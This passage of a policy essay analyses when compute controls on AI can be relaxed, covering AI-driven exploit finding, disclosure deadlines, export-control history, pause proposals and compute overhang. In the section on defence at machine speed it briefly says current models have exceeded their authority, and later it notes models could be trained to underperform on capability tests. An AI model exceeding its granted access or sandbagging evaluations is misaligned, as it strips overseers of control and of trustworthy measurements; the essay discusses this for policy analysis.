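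This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale yet. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them by November. But investigators don't see every attack, and GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, had been available for only about two months.

Keeping a flaw secret until everyone is ready has also become riskier. Researchers usually give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity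 Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

Shorter deadlines may speed up developers who have the staff to respond. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, warns that other maintainers will burn out and give up. Anthropic had just given maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Rewriting in a memory-safe language would often come too late for these same systems.

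### What more compute buys an attacker

AISI measured how a model's progress through "The Last Ones" depends on how many tokens it uses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that performance would probably keep improving beyond the limit of 100 million tokens, and that recent models gained the most from larger token budgets. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest within the usual token limit. Without that limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

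More compute improves hacking ability, but attackers can afford a lot of it. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 1,000 runs would cost $85,000, which is within reach of an organised criminal group. A richer defender would have an advantage only if results kept improving at budgets that such a group couldn't match, and AISI hasn't tested budgets that large. AISI plans to add active defences to its networks, which would show more directly how much compute helps a defender.

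### Defenders without the best models

Most organisations that need protection own little AI hardware, so the compute advantage helps them only if someone gives them access to a strong model. Anthropic widened access in October by merging Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware, the second adds authorised test attacks, and the third covers tests of high-risk systems such as power grids.

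What the same model will do depends heavily on the user's level of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. When the user had no approved access, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed four attempts with the lowest tier of access and 34 with the second. The safeguards were partly working as intended, because these were attack exercises, but a small team that wants to test its own defences this way needs the second tier, which individual researchers can't yet apply for.

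Governments can also cut off defenders' access to models. In June, the US government's decision to block foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led to the model's suspension worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). A hospital that relied on the model for its defences would have had to replace it immediately.

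Z.ai argues for open weights by citing the needs of small security teams, Baptista and Chen report. According to Axios, it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 for the two weeks before it released the weights. Anthropic's figures show that writing one serious patch takes about two weeks on average, which leaves no time to install it. Open weights let small teams work without anyone's permission, but they give attackers the same freedom. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about criminals running teams of hacking agents privately, where no AI company can watch them.

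### Performance ceilings and factories

Defenders also lose their advantage once attackers reach a performance ceiling. If a model can write a phishing email that looks exactly like a message from the victim's bank, a defender's better model has little left to detect in the text. Attackers don't need the best model to break into a computer through a published flaw, either. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that even without Mythos, researchers can already find many of the bugs it finds. But a ceiling would help defenders if a program had no findable flaws left, because a stronger model wouldn't help attackers search it.

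Defenders cannot rely on having more compute in biodefence, because the human body has no finite list of flaws that a developer can patch and every physical defence has to be manufactured. If a country needed 50 million reusable respirators and its factories made a million a week, production would take 50 weeks however much compute the government owned.

### Defence at machine speed

A defender system that acts without human approval needs broad access to the network it protects, so its mistakes can do as much damage as an attack. The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra show that current models can exceed their authority. A hospital therefore couldn't safely let such a system disconnect machines or change passwords on its own.

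Waiting for approval costs time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a network with several layers of defence, where detection races against the attacker at each layer. Let k be the average time an attacker needs to get through a layer, divided by the average time the defender needs to notice. In a simple version, the attacker gets through n layers undetected with probability

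(1 + k)^(−n).

With five layers and a k of 2, one attack in 243 succeeds. If AI makes attackers twice as fast, k falls to 1 and one attack in 32 succeeds. Three more layers would bring the figure back to one in 256.

Defenders can also slow the attacker down. A bank can hold large transfers for an hour, lock an account after repeated failed logins, or require a person to approve risky changes. These delays give people time to check what an AI system has flagged, and a bank can impose them without having a better model or more compute than the attacker.

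## How to decide that compute controls can be relaxed

Defences will be ready at different times. A country could stock respirators for its essential workers in one to three years, while rewriting 100 million lines of open-source code could take four to seven. A government that restricts compute in the meantime has to judge when enough of this work is done to relax the controls. An exit criterion is a condition, stated in advance, for doing so.

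Without exit criteria, a control can lapse while people still need it. Executive Order 14110's reporting rule for large training runs ended in January 2025 because a new president revoked the order, regardless of whether defences were ready. A control can also stay in place after it is no longer needed, because officials are used to it and nobody has to justify keeping it.

### Four ways to end a control

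A legislature can set an expiry date for a control, for example by limiting chip exports until the end of 2030. Everyone then knows how long they have, and supporters must defend the limit in public if they want to renew it. But the date is a guess about D, the lead time of the defence, made before most of the work has begun. If hospitals need until 2032 to be ready, the control ends two years early. If the legislature keeps renewing the law without looking at the evidence, the control is permanent in practice.

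Raising the threshold on a schedule spreads the relaxation over several years, so problems can show up before the control is gone. Suppose that regulators must approve training runs above 10^25 operations, and that this limit doubles every year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, the limit effectively loosens sixfold a year, compared with threefold if it had stayed fixed. After five years, developers could train without approval a model that would have needed almost 7,800 times the original limit at the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that to hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the smallest cluster size they monitor by two-thirds each year. The researchers therefore want to restrict research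 on algorithms too.

A test of defences fits the bridge argument most closely because it measures whether the defensive work is finished. It can still mislead, because inspectors can test only against attacks they know about, and a hospital that knows what they look for can fix those flaws and leave the rest. If the pass mark is too high, the controls will never be lifted.

Finally, a government can drop a control because it has stopped working. This saves the cost of a useless rule, but it ends the rule just when the danger has grown. When an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in August 2026, officials could have correctly concluded that compute control no longer kept that capability from criminals, but hospital networks would have been no safer. Such a finding is a reason to speed up the defences, but it doesn't show whether they are ready.

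### How the United States relaxed its supercomputer controls

The United States controlled supercomputer exports with a speed threshold that it raised over time, alongside findings that the old limit no longer worked. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the history of these controls for Congress. American officials worried that foreign governments would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons or manage battles. The officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1992 any exported computer above 195 MTOPS needed a licence.

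From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third, where civilian buyers needed a licence above these limits:

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
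| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. By 2004 some new desktop computers were faster than the 1996 limit.

Officials justified the increases mainly by availability. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a test for this, which Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), summarised in a report on the 1996 change. A product has "foreign availability" if restricted countries can freely get it from outside the United States, in enough quantity and of comparable quality to make the control ineffective. But McLoughlin and Fergusson note that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", the terms officials used when they raised the limits.

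The 2002 limit shows how closely the rule followed the market. A popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips ran at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the administration expected large numbers of these servers to reach the market early that year, and argued that other countries would sell them if American companies didn't.

A 1997 law was meant to make presidents consider more than availability. For each increase, the president had to tell Congress which foreign computers were available, what military uses the faster machines could have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly found these justifications inadequate, but the limits still rose. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the two justifications from that year covered only some military uses and did not explain how any of them would affect national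 security. Their evidence came from a 1998 study, which states that neither its researchers nor the government knew enough to judge which countries could use the computers productively.

GAO also called the control itself ineffective, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. In May 1999, when the limit was still 7,000 MTOPS, a committee advising the Commerce Department reported clusters of ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The control may still have caused buyers some inconvenience. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff without a vendor's software had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

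Nobody had to show that the United States was ready for rivals with faster computers. In 2000 GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures the country needed, the same question the bridge argument raises. The department replied that it was already reviewing similar issues, but it gave GAO no documents when asked for them.

The 1997 law also kept the controls on these computers in place after President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending them because they had no meaningful standard. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law. In early 2002 inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, some of which were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

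Replacing MTOPS with a better measure of speed did not settle which speeds were dangerous. By 2001, GAO, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Defense Science Board had all called for dropping MTOPS. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, adopted a new measure in December 2005, based on how fast a computer adds and multiplies long numbers. The United States followed in 2006, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

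It is hard to say whether the relaxations did any harm. Simulating nuclear explosions also requires data from real tests, which few countries have, so a faster computer alone would not have helped most buyers much. GAO complained that officials raised the limits without finding out whether doing so would cause harm.

### Exit terms in proposals to stop superintelligence

It is harder to decide when to lift restrictions meant to prevent loss of control of AI, because the defence that has to be ready is alignment. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in".

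Neither condition has a defined measure. Consensus might mean 60% of all AI researchers or 95% of alignment specialists, and buy-in might mean a poll or a referendum. Vague terms help a statement attract tens of thousands of signatures, but they could later lead two governments to disagree about whether the ban was over. Requiring public buy-in also goes beyond the bridge argument, because people could refuse superintelligence even if researchers had shown how to build it safely.

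Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, turn the idea into a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover models of a size that developers have already trained. The conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- an alignment field that has successfully solved problems for years;
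- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

These conditions are more specific than the Statement's, but they set no levels and leave the details open. Consensus about superintelligence would be the hardest to establish, because researchers would have no superintelligent system to study. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its members might also face a decision that has little to do with safety research. If they suspected a secret project, they would have to weigh the danger of keeping the agreement against the danger of abandoning it and building superintelligence themselves.

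AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a gradual exit called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the text of *AI 2040*, the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and use those systems, under heavy guard, for alignment research. Around 2040, once people were "very certain" that the systems were aligned, they would give the systems final control over matters such as launching nuclear weapons.

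The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes an entry for 2038 in which developers have a standard protocol for training honest models. Inspectors could check whether a developer had followed such a protocol, but someone would first have to show that the protocol works.

Plan A also includes reasons not to wait too long. Treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. Each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and the forecasters estimate that a secret project that size would need more than ten years to become decisive. Cheaper training would eventually let ordinary laboratories build dangerous systems. The plan therefore combines a test with a loose deadline, and the two could conflict if researchers were still unsure in 2045. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the authors' view that a complete stop, or Plan S, is better if the agreement is stable and stronger models would add little to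 safety research.

Plan A prepares for the agreement to fail by having China put its new data centres in Canada and the United States put its own in Mongolia. If either side broke the deal, the other could seize its chips or force their destruction. That would slow a renewed race, but both countries would keep the algorithms they had learned in the meantime.

### Criteria for one cyber and one biological capability

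The criteria can be more concrete for misuse. Suppose a government requires a licence for large training runs, and the licence forbids developers to release the weights of models with either capability below. The government could lift this ban for one capability at a time. The levels are illustrative, and regulators would need trials to set the actual levels.

| | Taking over a hospital network without human help | Coaching a novice to produce a known pathogen |
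|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of hospitals where an AI attacker can stop patient care | Share of DNA companies that catch disguised test orders, and share of essential workers who get a well-fitting respirator within a week |
| Level | Below 5%, in two tests six months apart | At least 90% on both, two years in a row |
| Who measures | A public testing institute that issues no licences | A standards body for the orders, and outside auditors for unannounced respirator drills |
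| Test of adaptation | Attackers use the best closed model, know the defences and have six months to prepare | Testers use the newest AI design tools to disguise harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences |
| What restores the control | A later result above 10%, or successful attacks of this kind on several hospitals | A later result below 80% on either measure |

Running the cyber test with the best closed model shows roughly what criminals could do about half a year later, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. Testers should attack copies of the networks, with real defenders on duty, because an attack on a working hospital could hurt patients.

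The biological criteria need two indicators because one failure would do so much more harm. A country can survive successful attacks on one in 20 hospitals, but a single engineered virus could spread everywhere. If screening fails, respirators still protect people. But passing both tests would show only that the country was better prepared, so a cautious government might also require the detection and vaccine milestones.

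The last row of the table works only if the government starts by relaxing the controls that are easiest to reimpose. If it lets customers use a model through a cloud company, it can later cut them off within a day. Exported chips are harder to recover. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how, in 1997, a Chinese military research institute returned an American computer it had obtained without a licence. But when Russia put 16 IBM computers in a nuclear weapons laboratory, two years of negotiations only got them moved to a commercial centre in the same town. Nobody can recall published weights, so their release should come last. The government should also keep its chip registry and reporting rules after it lifts the limits, because rebuilding them in an emergency could take too long.

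### Attacks that nobody has seen

Statistics can show how many hospitals the testers need. Suppose that an attack would succeed at a share p of all hospitals. If testers pick n hospitals at random, the chance that every attack fails is

(1 − p)^n.

If an attack would work at 5% of hospitals, the chance that it fails at all 59 hospitals tested is just under 5%. So if all 59 attacks fail, the testers can be 95% confident that the attack would work at fewer than 5% of hospitals. If one attack succeeds, they need to test 93 hospitals to support the same claim. To show with the same confidence that the share is below 1%, they need to test 299 hospitals with no successes.

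The computing for a run on AISI's simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85. At that price, 59 full attacks would cost about $5,000. Copying the networks and paying the defenders would cost far more.

But the calculation covers only the kind of attack that the testers used, and adding more hospitals to the sample would not change that. A test for memory errors in 2020 would not have revealed the flaw in Log4j, which was a feature working as designed. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly argue that evaluations of AI models can't detect unknown ways of failing.

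Regulators can partly address this by testing recovery as well as prevention. They could assume that an attacker has destroyed a hospital's network, and measure how long the staff take to restore essential care from offline backups. A hospital that does this within a day has some protection against any attack that disables its computers, including one that nobody has invented yet. Respirators similarly offer protection against new airborne viruses. There is no obvious equivalent for superintelligence, because people might be unable to recover from the first failure. Waiting for certainty would make any of these controls permanent, so exit criteria have to state how much risk the public will accept.

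### Who decides that the test has been passed

The people who run a control often benefit from keeping it. An agency gets staff and influence from issuing licences. Companies that sell closed models gain if the rules keep open-weight competitors off the market. The United States and China would gain power over other countries by running the council in MIRI's draft. Chip makers have the opposite interest. In the 1990s the computer industry pressed for higher limits and warned that foreign rivals would take its sales, although China bought only about 3% of American computer exports in 2004.

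Separating the tester from the licensing agency would reduce these conflicts. This would take some care in the United States, because the Commerce Department contains both the bureau that licenses chip exports and the institute that would test DNA screening software. Publishing the results would let outsiders check them, though testers would have to withhold details that would help attackers.

The rules also need a default for when the evidence is missing or disputed. If a government can quickly reverse a relaxation, as with access through a cloud company, the restriction should lapse unless the agency publishes a current test that justifies keeping it. If a mistake would be permanent, as with the release of weights, the restriction should stay until the defences pass their tests. The supercomputer law had no such default. Presidents had to explain every increase to Congress, but the increase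 took effect even if the explanation was inadequate.

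## What happens if the window closes before defences are ready

Compute controls can fail before defences are ready. A rival may gather enough smuggled chips to train a dangerous model, better algorithms may let small companies train one, or a developer may release the weights of one. Governments would then have to monitor more people, drop the controls, replace them with narrower ones, or accept more attacks.

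Their choice depends partly on how the control failed. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. They could recover from tampering with the devices that monitor chips. Tracking down chips that had already spread widely would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. The paper also finds no reliable sign that a government is about to pass a point of no return.

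### A threshold that has to keep falling

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train, and a government requires approval for every training run of that size. As algorithms improve, the government has to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability. The figures in the table are calculated for Nvidia H100s that run at 40% of full speed and rent for $2 an hour.

| Threshold (operations) | Cost of one run | H100s needed for three months | Runs the world's AI chips could do at once | Years until the threshold must fall this far |
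|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 32,000 | 600 | 0 |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 3,200 | 6,000 | 1 to 2 |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 320 | 60,000 | 2 to 4 |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | 32 | 600,000 | 3 to 6 |
| 10^22 | $14,000 | 3 | 6 million | 4 to 8 |

The shorter times assume that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, and the longer ones threefold. The number of runs is the roughly 20 million AI chips of late 2025 divided by the size of each cluster, counting every chip as an H100. It is therefore an upper limit on how many runs inspectors might have to check at once, and the number of developers would be much smaller.

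Only large companies can pay for the training runs at the top of the table. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no university laboratory or start-up would train at 10^26 operations. A university department could afford a run at 10^23, and many individuals could afford one at 10^22. Sastry and colleagues want compute rules to leave small-scale and consumer computing alone. This was possible in 2024 because data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A government that kept lowering its threshold would eventually have to regulate small-scale and consumer computing too. *The Closing Window* expects compute governance to become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

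The number of people to watch would rise much faster if somebody released such a model. Inspectors would have to look for anyone running it, which may take only a few chips, so their task would shift at once from the top of the table to the bottom.

Governments could slow the threshold's fall by restricting research on algorithms. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking the researchers who could advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly, which is conceivable while there are few of them. This would stop working if they moved to an uncooperative country or if AI systems took over the research. A milder measure is to steer small buyers towards renting chips in the cloud, which would let them do their work while keeping most chips in a limited number of known data centres.

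### Bostrom's hypothesis and its critics

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers how far such monitoring might have to go. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, a discovery in biology might let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily obtained materials. Bostrom argues that dealing with every black ball of this kind would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, in some cases before the technology is invented. Toner's uranium analogy describes a similar progression, from inspecting enrichment plants to inspecting everyone's land.

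The argument depends on how much damage one person can do. Suppose that a billion people could use a dangerous technology and one in ten million wanted to. That makes 100 people, and surveillance that stopped 99% of them would still miss one. The world can cope if that person can only shut down a hospital for a week, but not if they can start a pandemic that nobody can contain. In that second case, Bostrom's demand for near-total surveillance follows. But a country with enough respirators and clean indoor air would suffer less from the same virus, and it could build these defences without surveillance.

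*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts for the sake of argument that black balls (inventions that by default destroy the civilisation that makes them) exist, but rejects worldwide state surveillance as unhelpful. Its author and a reader disagree about whether Bostrom recommends such surveillance or only analyses it. Bostrom writes conditionally, describing what civilisation would need in order to handle such inventions. The distinction matters because a government that could watch everyone could also suppress its opponents, and might be impossible to remove.

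Some of the intrusion may be avoidable. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that would let a regulator learn only whether a computation followed the rules. Barnett and Scher suggest AI monitors whose memory the operator wipes, so that no person sees the private material the monitors examined. Such designs would limit what officials learn about people, but officials would still decide what to forbid.

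### When a cap comes off

A government that can't keep tightening a control may drop it. The danger then is an overhang, the unused capacity that builds up under a restriction. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

Let c be the share of training compute that a cap removed, g the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and t the number of years the cap lasted. When the cap ends, the effective compute available for a training run can rise by a factor of

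g^t / (1 − c).

Ending a cap that removed 90% of compute increases available compute tenfold, and ending one that removed 99% increases it 100-fold. If algorithms improved threefold a year for two years, each operation also does nine times as much useful work, so effective compute increases by a factor of 90 to 900.

The factor of nine counts towards the jump only if developers could not use the new methods while the cap was in force. If they used the methods in smaller runs, their models had already improved, and lifting the cap adds only the factor of 10 to 100. Developers might also have bought more chips in the meantime. The last column below assumes that their stock of chips grew fivefold a year, as the compute used for the largest models does now.

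| Compute removed by the cap | Restored at once | With two years of unused algorithms | With two years of extra chips as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10-fold | 90-fold | 2,250-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 900-fold | 22,500-fold |

Without a cap, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year, so a 90-fold jump is equivalent to about 20 months of ordinary progress. The jump still doesn't put developers ahead of where they would have been, because two uncapped years would have given them 225 times the effective compute they started with. When a two-year cap of any size ends, they have nine times their starting effective compute if nobody has added chips, and the full 225 times if they kept adding chips at the usual rate. AI Impacts asks whether developers would merely resume their old rate of progress after a pause or catch up completely. By this arithmetic, the answer depends mostly on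 whether they kept buying chips.

An overhang is dangerous because capabilities jump suddenly, which gives defenders no time with the intermediate models. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities could "jump up almost overnight", and more so after a longer pause. A large training run takes weeks or months, so "overnight" is an exaggeration unless developers already have a finished model they were forbidden to use.

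Export bans create much less overhang than caps on use. A country that regains access to foreign chips has to order them, wait for delivery and build data centres. A cap on training runs leaves the chips running in data centres, ready for a larger job, and Buterin's emergency pause would leave most of them idle. A reader commented at AI Impacts that in other technologies, research on the technology itself is usually the bottleneck, so unused hardware doesn't build up. AI may differ because compute gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models, although a strict cap would probably slow the fall in prices by reducing demand for chips.

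Supporters of caps reply that smaller experiments also slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tests this by checking how many innovations in a catalogue of past ones researchers could have developed under a given limit, such as letting each actor own no more than five H100s. The paper concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they may slow it somewhat.

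Counting innovations probably understates the effect, because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a method that transforms the field. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains came from methods that work best in large runs. If a cap reduced algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the factor of nine would fall to 2.25, and the jump would be about 22 to 225 times. Slower research would therefore make the jump smaller, but it would not reduce the number of chips that the cap had kept out of training.

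Regulators can reduce the shock by lifting a cap in stages. If they double the limit every six months, a tenfold increase takes 20 months and a hundredfold increase takes 40. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives a reason why the spare chips could even be useful. In his model, compute quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety research. But somebody has to hold the laboratory to that path, and nobody may have the authority to do so if the control has collapsed.

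### If an international pause breaks down

The overhang could be much larger under Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for joint American and Chinese restraint. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software from about 2030 while both countries keep adding chips. Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster.

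If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 (5²) times faster than in 2030. If the agreement failed in 2040, the explosion would be 625 (5⁴) times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Forethought thinks this could make a broken agreement much worse than no agreement, especially if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion. Someone who already considered catastrophe nearly certain would see little extra harm in the speed.

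Forethought also doubts that either country would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. Destroying the data centres would also leave China with a tenth of America's compute instead of about half, because both countries would still have chips in storage and America would have far more of them.

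The time available to respond to cheating also shrinks during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind a leader that had stopped would at first need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because its compute would have kept growing. In Gan's main example, it is in both countries' interest to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's full pause lasts five years, longer than either period. Gan's inputs are assumptions, so these figures are not forecasts, but the response time shrinks whenever chips accumulate during a pause.

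Forethought leans towards the opposite design, in which governments stop construction of data centres and chip factories and let software advance slowly. If that proved too risky, they could add chips later, whereas few governments would agree to destroy chips they already had. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and Forethought isn't sure which design is safer.

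### Narrower restrictions

A government that can no longer limit training could still restrict models with particular abilities. It might let developers release the weights of any model except those that can, for instance, take over a hospital network. Sastry and colleagues think restrictions in advance make the most sense when the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. That would include engineered pandemics but exclude most fraud.

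Puri warns that tests of dangerous abilities soon go out of date, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. A restriction on release also fails if even one capable developer ignores it. A restriction is most likely to work while there are only a few such developers, and China's proposed export ban on hacking tools suggests that Beijing might cooperate. But hacking and ordinary programming skills overlap, so a ban on releasing models that are good at hacking could soon block any model that is good at programming.

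For biological threats, governments can control physical inputs instead of compute. An AI-designed virus is harmless until somebody makes it in a laboratory, and Puri recommends guarding the materials and datasets that an attack would need. Every tenfold fall in the compute requirement makes ten times as many training runs possible, but better algorithms don't increase the number of makers of gene-length DNA, which IFP puts at about 200. Inspecting DNA companies is therefore the better investment even while compute controls still work. Inspection will become harder as laboratories buy machines that make DNA on site, and it has no equivalent in hacking, which needs only a computer and a connection.

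### Living with more attacks

People already live with a good deal of computer crime. Puri cites an FBI estimate that businesses lost $2.9 billion to email fraud in 2023, about 0.01% of US GDP. In a survey by the security company McAfee, a quarter of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had.

The yearly harm from attacks that interrupt a service is roughly

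H = N × q × t × c,

where N is the number of attempts, q the share that succeed, t the days until the service recovers and c the cost of each day. If cheap AI multiplies N by ten, a hospital system that cuts its recovery time from 20 days to two suffers no more harm than before. Redundancy reduces c, for example when a neighbouring hospital takes the patients. This works only if the neighbour is still open, and attackers could close both at once if they run the same software. Hospitals therefore need some backups that don't share software with the main system, such as printed records of patients' medicines.

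Liability can compensate victims and give companies a reason to prevent the next attack. It works only if a court can find the defendant and the defendant can pay. A software company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, whether its negligence causes $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Barnett and Scher add that some attackers, such as suicide terrorists, have nothing to fear from punishment afterwards.

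More attacks are tolerable if each one does limited damage, the victims can recover, and others can learn from it before the next. Most fraud meets these conditions, as do attacks that shut a single company or a well-prepared hospital for a few days. Disinformation is a harder case, because nobody can compensate a country for an election result that disinformation changed. A regional blackout lasting several weeks would not meet the conditions, because water, food and medical care depend on electricity. An uncontained pandemic or a loss of control over AI would meet none of them.

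Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defences because the defences would have to be good enough against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five such threats, and each defence had an independent 90% chance of being adequate, the chance that all five were adequate would be only 59%. A country could therefore accept more fraud and ransomware while keeping strict controls on the few materials needed to cause a pandemic.

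### Compared with never having had controls

A control that fails early may still have been worth having. Without it, defenders would have had W₀ years to work. With it they had W₀ + Δ, but perhaps worked more slowly because they felt safer. Let p be their pace under the control as a share of what it would have been otherwise. They got more done with the control if

p > W₀ / (W₀ + Δ).

Suppose that W₀ is two years. If the control added two years, defenders made more progress than they would have without it as long as they worked at more than half their normal pace. If it added only six months, they had to work at more than 80% of their normal pace. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment researchers could waste even a long delay, and points to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when they had no general AI system to experiment on. That comparison is weaker now because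 researchers can experiment on today's models.

The delay prevents some attacks even if defenders make no extra progress. But controlling compute may also have concentrated power. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could capture the regulator, that hackers would target its records, and that somebody could hijack the mechanisms for switching off chips remotely. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI and could open some paths to authoritarian rule. These dangers grow with the number of people under surveillance. A registry of a few hundred large clusters gives officials little power over private life, but monitoring everyone who has three chips would give them a great deal, and they might keep it after the control had failed.

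The control may also have strengthened rivals. Export controls have helped Chinese toolmakers win a larger share of their home market, although China still makes few advanced chips. An agreement could strengthen a rival more than a ban would. According to Forethought, Plan A would raise China's share of the world's compute from 8% to 20% by 2040 and reduce America's from 80% to 35%, with new algorithms open to both. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would face a much stronger competitor than if it had never signed.

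The ban on exporting EUV machines to China would probably have been worthwhile even if it ended tomorrow, because it has delayed Chinese chipmaking for years without putting any private citizen under surveillance or leaving a stock of idle chips in China. By contrast, a two-year cap on training runs could easily do more harm than good if it ended all at once after developers had kept buying chips and hospitals had put off repairing their systems.
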